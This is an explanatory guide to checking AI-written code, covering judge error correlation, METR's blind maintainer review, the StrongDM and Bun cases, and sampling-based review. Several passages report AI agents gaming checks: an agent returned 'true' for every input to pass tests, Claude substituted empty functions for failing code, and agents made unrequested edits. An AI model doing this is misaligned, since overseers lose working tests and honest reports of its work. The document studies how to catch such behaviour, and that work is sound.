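Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two answers. The errors of ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. The errors of Opus and Haiku on the 55 wrong patches have a correlation of about 0.57, so the pair is worth about 1.3 reviewers. The formula measures how much independent information a panel provides, not its accuracy, and the three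 strong judges still had the most accurate majority vote on the study's main benchmark.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar pattern on a text-classification task. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

Choosing models from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, strong models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may become more alike, even across companies.

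The best evidence for using reviewers from different companies comes from an experiment closer to code review. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. Song also excluded some Claude records because their origin was uncertain, and the remaining ones lack the model's original output.

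*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five models on 150 code samples, and on 19 of the samples none of the models found anything. The paper also concludes that a second model mostly adds false alarms and finds few new bugs, but its figures don't support this. They show a pair of models finding a smaller share of the bugs than one of the two found alone, which is impossible when their findings are combined.

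Running several reviewers can still be worthwhile if each one looks for something different. Danjou, in *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, describes having many agents review a change, each with its own focus, such as security or missing error handling. He accepts that they share a base model and its blind spots, so he relies on deterministic checks and his own final look to catch what they miss. He says he can't prove his agents catch more than he would alone.

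Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest trying a better prompt before adding more agents. Using several agents improved bug detection by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost, while prompts that encouraged a single agent to explore more of the codebase improved it by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by about 10%.

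## How automated passes compare with maintainers' decisions

The studies so far mostly check a grader against stricter tests or other models. METR (2026) instead asked maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, whether they would merge the patches that passed. The March research note is titled *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*.

### METR's blind review

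METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. By METR's counts, 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 were apparently failing patches from a pilot and a side check.

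The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to how they were at the time of each issue. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and rated the patch's progress toward being mergeable.

METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. With so few patches, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 54% to 80%.

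### Adjusting for the human baseline

If maintainers reject a third of the patches that their own projects accepted, some of their rejections of AI patches probably aren't the agent's fault either. METR allows for this by dividing each score by the human patches' score on the same measure. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, and maintainers would merge 24 of those 60 patches:

| | Tests | Maintainers | Gap |
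|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, raw | 60% | 24% | 36 points |
| Human patches | 100% | 68% | |
| Agent, normalised | 60% | 35% | 25 points |

All the human patches pass the tests, so the adjustment changes only the maintainers' column.

METR's results are close to this example. Averaged over the five models, the test score was 34.9 points above the raw merge rate and 24.2 points above the normalised one. These gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and a raw merge rate of about 23%, so maintainers would have merged roughly 40% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR's headline that about half of the passing patches wouldn't be merged uses the normalised rate. With the raw rate, the figure is about 60%.

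The normalisation is the same correction that a team can apply to an imperfect model grader, with the maintainers as the grader. METR assumes that maintainers reject a third of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the share of good ones among the agent's 60 passes would be 52% instead of 59%. METR has a little evidence that maintainers rarely accept bad patches, since only one of the 27 issues covered by the 31 failing patches had a failing patch that a maintainer considered valid. But a patch that fails its tests is probably easier to recognise as bad than one that passes.

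METR also treats the 68% as exact when calculating its error margins. If the true baseline were 54%, the normalised gap in the example would be about 16 points, and if it were 80%, about 30. The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on the baseline, but a substantial gap remains in both cases.

### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

The maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch. For the login fault, a patch that still admits a request with no password fails on *core functionality*. One that fixes the login but stops password resets from working *breaks other code*. One that copies the project's `refuse` function instead of calling it has a *code quality* problem.

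The mix of reasons patches weren't mergeable changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more mergeable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more patches that passed the tests without properly solving the issue. Opus 4's patches were hardly more mergeable than 3.7 Sonnet's, but fewer failed the tests and more fell short only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 had almost as many passing patches as Sonnet 4.5 (61 to 63), but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

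METR also tried a looser standard, in case maintainers had rejected patches only over style. It counted a passing patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a level that about 85% of the human patches reached. Test scores were still 23.8 points higher than the raw success rate on this measure.

The normalised gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the large gap there could come from the project or from that reviewer's standards.

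### Limits of the comparison

The agents had one attempt at each task and no feedback. Human contributors usually revise their work after review, so METR was comparing an agent's first draft with a person's finished patch. METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. As METR suggests, it would be fairer to compare how long agents and people take to reach a mergeable patch.

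The reviewers also worked without their usual automated checks, because METR couldn't keep those running on old versions of the projects. METR told them that the patches had passed tests. This could have made them more trusting, or led them to reject patches over formatting errors that a tool would normally have caught earlier. Other choices favoured the agents. METR asked reviewers to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write proper ones, and it removed leftover debugging files from the patches. The blinding was also imperfect, because a maintainer might remember a human patch already in the project. If that happened often, the 68% is probably too high.

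The reviewers saw each issue several times, with patches from different models, and this repetition might have made them harsher or more lenient. METR checked and found no sign of either.

These changes were small, with the human versions averaging about 17 changed lines. In 2025, METR studied much larger changes, averaging over 500 lines, but that study covered only 18 tasks and one model, and its reviewers were METR's own staff. METR says the two studies aren't strictly comparable, so comparing them can't establish whether the gap grows with the size of the change.

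The evidence that the gap is growing over time is weaker. METR reports that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than normalised merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points, and calls this weak evidence. If the analysis includes only models that were state of the art at release, the difference drops to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn the trend is reversed.

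Even if the gap between the test pass rate and the share of patches maintainers would accept is really widening, passing patches may not be getting worse. The gap also grows when models pass more tests, because there are more passing patches to reject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on about 32% of the tasks, and Sonnet 4.5, released 15 months later, passed on about 66%. If maintainers found 58% of both models' passing patches acceptable, which is about the normalised average, the gap would still grow from 13 points to 28. That is about 12 points a year, more than the increase METR observed.

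METR also converted the results into 50% time horizons. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The benchmark's tasks don't vary enough in length to make either number precise, but METR considers the large difference reliable.

### Evidence from 2026 models

The newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blind review with models released in 2026, so the size of the gap is unknown for the agents that teams use now. Two other pieces of work are similar, but in neither do maintainers decide on each patch.

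In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked the public pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users and compared them with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Having Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five ordinary model upgrades, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

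Hua concludes that higher benchmark scores didn't lead to more finished work. But the merge rate had little room to rise, because developers who upgraded were already getting 94.5% of their pull requests merged. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the pull request's author merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% had no approval from any other account. A merge in these data therefore usually means that a developer was satisfied with the agent's work. Hua also checked some outcomes with more room to improve, such as merging within an hour and failed automated checks, and they didn't change significantly either. That makes the result more credible, but it doesn't show what an independent maintainer would have decided.

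Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to test whether a maintainer would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by open-source maintainers, who spent more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, meaning that failing them would stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero.

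In one task, the agent must write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning the program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is the same either way, so the patch would pass an ordinary test. A blocker rejects the patch because a later change to `LOG_WARNING` would affect only the first line.

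At launch in June, Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the 100 hardest tasks, 34.3%. By September, Anthropic reported 54.4% for Opus 5.5, according to CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmarks. The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark, and the later one gives zero to runs that looked up solutions online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Models seem to be getting better at meeting maintainers' written criteria. But tests and a language model apply those criteria, and Lu and colleagues don't report how often their verdict matches a maintainer's own decision on the same patch.

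### Passing patches that leave a security hole

An expert can also judge whether a patch fully repairs a vulnerability, which is a narrower question than whether to merge it. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, had AI agents build 353 small software projects and plant security vulnerabilities in them. The agent under test must find and repair the vulnerabilities, and it passes only if the software still works and every hidden attack fails. A security expert judged 8 of 100 passing patches to be incomplete repairs.

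Luo and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 100 passes. They were probably all the passes of the highest-scoring agent, GLM-5.3 in the Terminus-2 harness, because its pass rate of 28.33% is 100 out of 353. If so, removing the 8 incomplete repairs would lower its score to 26.1%, level with the uncorrected score of second-placed GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of incomplete repairs has a 95% interval of about 4% to 15% and depends on expert judgement of one patch per task.

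The 8% is far below METR's rejection rate, for at least two reasons. The expert judged only whether the repair was complete, so clumsy code could still pass. The tests were also stronger than those in SWE-bench. Luo and colleagues admitted a task only if its hidden grader caught every fault they had planted in the reference solution. Even so, some repairs protected one route into the software and left another open, much as a login fix might cover the website but not the mobile app.

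### Edits that nobody needed

Maintainers often dislike patches that change more than they have to, and agents' patches are larger than people's. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (November 2026), Goel, Steenhoek and Hu examined 7,660 passing patches from 18 models to see whether the extra changes were necessary. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring lines, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. In a login patch that restores the password comparison and also renames a variable, undoing the comparison makes a test fail, so that block is needed, but the tests still pass without the rename, so it counts as unneeded.

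On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. Most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%), which a maintainer may welcome. When only code is counted, the median model changed slightly fewer lines than the developer. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in a developer's.

The tests may not exercise a useful block, though. To check, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote scripts comparing how the software behaved with and without each apparently unneeded block. Goel and colleagues then counted a block as needed if it changed behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. This reversed the result, with 7.5% of the agents' code blocks unneeded and 3% of the developers'. But the rule favours developers, because their patch is the standard. When a block counted as needed if it changed behaviour at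 all, the agents again had a slightly smaller share of unneeded blocks, 2.2% against 3%. The study therefore doesn't settle whether agents or people add more unneeded code.

It does show that reviewers can't skip these blocks. Of the agents' blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests, 89% changed what the software does. For 45%, the developer's patch behaved like the version without the block, so the agent had changed behavior that the developer had left alone. When Goel and colleagues asked the models to justify each edit and drop the rest, the models removed only 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of the blocks they dropped were needed.

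No person has labelled any of these blocks, so nobody knows how many a maintainer would object to. The study also can't explain METR's rejections, because METR doesn't report how many of its code quality complaints were about unnecessary changes.

### Maintainers as a standard

METR's human baseline shows that maintainers' decisions are noisy, but not why. The two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches, so the baseline doesn't directly measure how often two people disagree about the same one. The 68% figure comes from comparing one maintainer's decision now with the project's decision at the time. The decisions could differ because of personal taste, standards that have risen since, or the missing automated checks. Many of the rejections were probably over small things, since the maintainers rated the human patches, on average, 90% of the way to mergeable. METR expects standards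 to keep changing as agents write and review more open-source code, so a baseline measured this year may not suit next year's patches.

Ordinary merge records are harder to interpret than METR's reviews, because people also merge or close pull requests for reasons unrelated to the code. Qi and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Tsay and others of 659,501 pull requests, in which an author's history with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did. Hiding the author's identity, as METR did, removes much of that effect. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes research that traced most rejections of agent pull requests to abandoned reviews, duplicates, and failed builds or tests. A duplicate patch can still be correct. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 717 manually inspected pull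 requests.

Maintainers may ask for revisions even when correctness isn't in dispute. *MathlibPR* (2026) studies a library of formal mathematics, where a computer checks the proofs when it builds the library. It pairs the accepted version of each pull request with an earlier version that had already built successfully. The revisions in between presumably had more to do with how the mathematics was written and organised than with whether it was valid. Language models barely beat chance at picking the accepted version, so it would be risky to rely on a model grader for this judgement without calibrating it first.

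A team that uses its own reviewers to check its graders should record the reason for each rejection as well as the verdict. If a reviewer finds that a login patch that passed still accepts a missing password, the team needs another test. If the patch copies `refuse`, the team can add a criterion to its rubric. If somebody else has already fixed the login, the rejection is irrelevant to the grader. The team can also include a few unlabelled patches that it merged months ago, and have two people review some of the same patches. This would show how much of the team's rejection rate is noise and how much of that noise comes from disagreement between reviewers.

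## Choosing how much human review to keep

StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to company systems, has gone further than most in replacing human review with automated evaluation. In July 2025 it formed a three-person AI team that would write no code by hand. The team's rules also forbid people to review code, McCarthy (2026) writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. McCarthy is StrongDM's chief technology officer, so this is the company's own account.

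### What StrongDM checks instead

The team began with ordinary tests, but its agent soon gamed them with shortcuts such as returning "true" for every input. So the team switched to *scenarios*, which describe everything a user does to reach a goal. In one scenario, a new employee might ask for access to the finance folder, open a file there and lose her access on the day she leaves the company.

StrongDM's team often stores its scenarios outside the codebase, so they work like held-out tests. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares them to aggressive testing by an outside quality team. Each scenario covers a whole task, so it can also catch the kind of failure that SpecBench found when programs had to combine their features.

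Somebody still has to think of the scenarios. McCarthy shows an interface for curating "synthetic" ones, which suggests that models draft them and people choose among them. If nobody considers what happens when a manager removes an employee's access while the employee has a file open, no scenario will test it.

A language model can judge whether each run succeeded. The team then calculates *satisfaction*, the share of observed runs, across all scenarios, that would probably satisfy the user. A percentage suits StrongDM because much of its software contains AI components, whose output varies between runs. But an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose a team runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, and the only failures are the 20 runs in which a dismissed employee tries to log in and succeeds. Satisfaction is still 98%. Requiring certain scenarios to pass every time would be safer. The team also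 needs to calibrate the model's verdicts against people's, and McCarthy doesn't report how often the two agree.

StrongDM also built simulated copies of six outside services, including Okta, which manages employees' logins, and the workplace chat service Slack. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies without reaching usage limits or paying fees. It can also imitate failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

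The copies themselves need checking. As Willison understands it, coding agents built them from the services' public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created them, says he aimed for full compatibility with each service's most popular public client libraries, the code other programs use to communicate with it. Those libraries have to work with the real service, so they provide a useful outside check, but only on the requests they make. If the real Okta took a minute to cut off a dismissed employee while the copy did so immediately, StrongDM's product could pass every scenario and still leave her access open for that minute. A team could find some of these differences by regularly sending the same requests to the copy and to a test account on the real service.

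McCarthy's account shows that a team can work this way, but it gives no figures for defects or security incidents, so it doesn't show how reliable the team's products are. Willison visited the team in October 2025 and was impressed by the simulated services, but he calls security software "the last thing you would expect" to contain unreviewed AI code. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on model fees for each engineer. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month and finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

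### Who answers for code that nobody read

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) uses StrongDM to raise three legal problems, which concern liability, disclosure and contracts. If an access system fails because of an error that no person saw, the fault might lie with the engineers who designed the process, the company that sold the product or the provider of the AI model. A vendor can truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the software and other agents tested it, but the customer can't judge whether the testing was adequate because no industry standard defines an adequate satisfaction score. The contract usually still has the disclaimers that vendors used when people wrote and reviewed every line.

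According to the essay, vendors might eventually offer warranties tied to scenario coverage or the accuracy of their simulated services, but nobody has done so yet, partly because insurers have no category for such software.

These are open questions, and the essay doesn't discuss a court case that would help answer them. It also understates how much people do at StrongDM. It says that no human wrote the tests, but elsewhere says that people curate the scenarios. Its warning that the builder and the tester may share blind spots is better founded, since AI reviewers tend to miss the same faults. For each release, a team that merges unread code can at least record which checks ran, what they found and who decided that they were enough. The record won't settle who is liable, but without it the team may be unable to explain a failure to a customer or a court.

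### The Bun port

Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, already had a standard of correctness, whereas StrongDM builds new software and has to invent its own. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had frequent memory errors, and Rust's compiler rejects many errors of that kind. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the port took 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000 in model fees at public prices. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the port's success.

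The main evaluator was Bun's existing test suite. It is written in TypeScript and tests Bun's behaviour from the outside, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, about 60,600 tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Willison calls the suite a crucial factor, because agents could keep working until the new version matched the old one. Rust's compiler also gave the agents a list of about 16,000 errors to fix. Two separate Claude reviewers then examined each piece of translated code. One of them found code that the compiler had accepted but that released memory while another library was still using it.

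Sumner spent his time mostly on the process. He read the translation guide that Claude had drafted and monitored the agents' output. When Claude began substituting empty functions for ones that wouldn't compile, he changed the agents' instructions and let them make the repairs. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were running and none were skipped, and he tried several commands by hand. He also checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences, and he read much of the code, but not all of it, alongside the original.

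By July the team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig version performed a necessary step inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true, and that step always ran. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the released program, so the step disappeared too, and a feature that updates web pages as developers edit them sometimes broke. The fault didn't occur in the builds that programmers use for debugging, and a person comparing the two versions line by line could easily have missed it. Another fault reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects exceeded.

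More faults appeared after the public release on 20 August. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), the notes for the next version, lists 15 fixes for things that had worked before 1.4.0, the first Rust release. For example, some network requests with short time limits had ended too early. The port may not have caused all of these faults, because *Bun 1.4* (2026), the release announcement, also describes many new features and other changes. Bun's notes for version 1.4.2 report two faults that 1.4.1 introduced. One wasted memory, but the affected function still returned the right value, so a test that checked only the value would have passed.

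Nobody knows how many faults a team of people would have introduced in the same port, and Sumner says the Rust version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. The port seems to have gone well by ordinary standards, but it had advantages that most work lacks. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, says anyone copying the method needs an extremely robust test suite, an engineer who knows the codebase very well and a large budget for tokens. The port also had an older version to compare it with, which a new feature does not.

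### Sorting changes by risk

Teams rarely need one rule for all their code. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, says he no longer reads code and advises others to stop, but makes an exception for critical infrastructure and for code that could endanger lives. A team can draw finer distinctions by asking three questions about each change:

- How much harm could it do if it's wrong?
- Can the team undo the effects? Reverting a patch restores the old code, but it doesn't recover deleted records or make a leaked password secret again.
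- How much of the requirement can tests check?

The answers suggest how to review the change:

| | Tests can check nearly all of the requirement | Tests can check only part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm, easy to undo | Automatic acceptance (correcting a date format in exported files) | Sampled review (rewording a help page) |
| Moderate harm, possible to undo | Sampled review (speeding up the calendar's search) | Full review (merging duplicate calendar entries) |
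| Severe harm, or impossible to undo | Full review (changing how the server encodes passwords) | Full review (the login fix) |

Under automatic acceptance, a patch merges once it passes the executable graders and any AI reviewer. Sampled review works the same way, except that someone later reads a random selection of the merged patches. Full review means that a person who knows the code reads the patch and tries it before it merges. A quick approval without comment doesn't count. Teams judge where to draw the boundaries between these levels, and a bank will draw them differently from a games company.

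Testability is the easiest of the three to misjudge, because a large suite with no failures looks reassuring. *The Structural Engineer's Other Job* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an app written mostly by AI agents, along with more than 150 tests that operate it through a browser. When users said they were going to a concert, the app saved their reply but sometimes failed to announce it in their friends' feed. The agent's test confirmed that the reply button was there but never opened the feed. Another button, for watching a concert online, disappeared every evening because of a time-zone error, and the test only looked for it during the day.

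Requirements like these involve several steps, stored data or particular times, and they are even harder to test when separate services have to work together. A change that affects one of them belongs in the right-hand column until a test follows the whole sequence, no matter how many other tests pass. Mutation testing can help a team decide when to move it.

A program should assign the class, based on the files that the patch changes. The agent shouldn't assign it, because it might label its own work as low-risk. Nor should anyone assign it from the request alone, because agents sometimes make edits that nobody asked for, and those edits often change behaviour. If the request is to reword the login page but the patch also changes the code that compares passwords, the patch needs full review. So does any patch that changes the tests, the graders or the rules for assigning classes.

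Some changes are too large to read in full. The Bun port added just over a million lines, which would take a reviewer about 2,500 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. A team can split such a change into smaller ones or, before merging, look for ways to reduce the harm from missed faults. Sumner reduced the risk by merging the port months before the public release, which gave the team time to find faults while the old version remained available.

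StrongDM's access-control software belongs in the bottom row of the table, yet no person reads its code. Its scenarios would have to be much better than most test suites to justify that, and McCarthy doesn't show that they are.

### How many changes to read

For sampled review, a program picks merged changes at random, and a reviewer checks them for defects. It's important to decide beforehand what counts as a defect. METR's maintainers rejected many passing patches over code quality, so a team that cares about maintainability should count those problems too, preferably as a separate figure.

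Suppose a share $p$ of all accepted changes is defective. If the reviewer recognises every defect, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen changes contain none is

$$(1-p)^n$$

To find the highest defect rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 60 changes and no defects, $p_{\max}$ is 4.9%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of accepted changes are defective. With 300 changes and no defects, it is 1.0%. The approximation $3/n$ gives nearly the same results and is easy to compute without a calculator.

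After a clean sample of 60, the defect rate could still be as high as the 5% limit. For a team that merges 400 such changes a month, that would be 20 defective changes. That may be acceptable for help pages. Lowering the limit to 1% takes five times as much reading, which at half an hour per change is 150 hours instead of 30.

One defect among the 60 raises the limit to about 7.7%. To get back to 5%, the team would have to read 93 changes in total and find no other defects. It should choose the sample size in advance, because a team that keeps reading until the result looks good will underestimate the defect rate.

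The calculation also assumes that the changes come from a stable process. A team that reads 60 changes a month needs five months to reach 300. If it adopts a new coding model in the third month, the earlier changes provide little evidence about the new model's work, so it makes sense to start counting again. Each class of change also needs its own count. A random sample of 300 changes from the whole codebase might include 15 that affect billing. Even if all 15 are correct, as many as 18% of billing changes could be defective.

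### Rare faults and faults that readers miss

Sampling is a poor defence against faults that are rare and severe. Suppose one accepted change in 1,000 lets strangers into customers' accounts. A sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including such a change. At 400 changes a month, the team will merge about five of these faults a year. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean reviews, which is more changes than the team merges in seven months. By then a customer would probably have found the fault. The table therefore requires full review for changes that could do severe harm, however clean the samples have been.

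The calculation is also too optimistic if the reviewer misses defects. If she recognises a share $s$ of the defects in front of her, a clean sample limits only the defects that she can see:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n\,s}$$

With a reviewer who catches only half of all defects, the limits double to about 10% after 60 changes and 2% after 300. If she can't recognise a certain kind of defect, no number of reviews will reveal it. Meiklejohn had read the patch for the concert feature and thought it looked right. He learned of the fault only days later, when he noticed how few posts were appearing.

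A team can estimate the reviewer's detection rate $s$ by planting known faulty patches in the sample, as in an audit for gaming. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20, $s$ is about 0.6, and a clean sample of 300 gives an upper limit of 1.7% on the fault rate. But the 95% interval for $s$ runs from about 39% to 78%, and at the lower end the limit rises to 2.6%. The planted faults should resemble those that agents make, since a reviewer who spots obvious mistakes may still miss subtle ones.

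Besides reading the patch and running new tests, the reviewer can carry out a user's whole task. In the concert app, she would announce that she was going to a show, then log in as a friend to look for the announcement. Reviewing some changes again after three months would catch defects that became apparent only after the first review.

### Staged release and monitoring

Faults will still get past the graders and the reviewers, so the team should limit how many people each fault can affect. In a *staged release*, the team gives a new version to its own staff, then to a small share of users, and expands only if nothing goes wrong. It keeps the old version ready and the stored data in a form that both versions can read, because otherwise it may be unable to switch back.

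Claude Code, which runs on Bun, began using the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, two months before the public release. Willison confirmed this by finding the unreleased version number in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed a difference. Prisma, which hosts other companies' applications, tested a preview version on faults that had affected its own service. In one, an application that resumed after a pause waited forever for database connections that no longer existed. The Bun team also began testing its parsers, the components that read code and data files, with generated inputs. By July, about 100 billion runs had led to roughly 15 bug fixes.

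Still, the 15 faults that version 1.4.1 fixed initially went undetected. Early users reveal only the faults in features they use, and Claude Code presumably uses only some of Bun's features.

A small first stage can also end too soon. Suppose a fault affects one login in 10,000, the product handles 100,000 logins a day, and 1% of users have the new version. Together, those users log in about 1,000 times a day, so after a week there's an even chance that none of them has encountered the fault. A team can use this kind of calculation to decide how long to wait before expanding the release. Waiting can't replace full review for a fault that does its damage the first time it occurs.

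Monitoring has to cover results as well as error messages. The concert app produced an error each time it failed to post an announcement, but other code suppressed it, and users saw a confirmation. A chart comparing the number of replies with the number of announcements would have exposed the problem. The patch that lets any password open any account is harder to notice, because successful logins look normal. To catch it, the team can run a script every few minutes that tries a wrong password on a test account in the live product and alerts someone if the login succeeds.

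When a defect turns up, the team reverts the change if it can and treats it like any other false accept, adding a test and searching for similar patches. That kind of change then goes back to full review until the team has another clean sample from the improved process. A new kind of change can also start with a person reading every patch until the results justify reading fewer.
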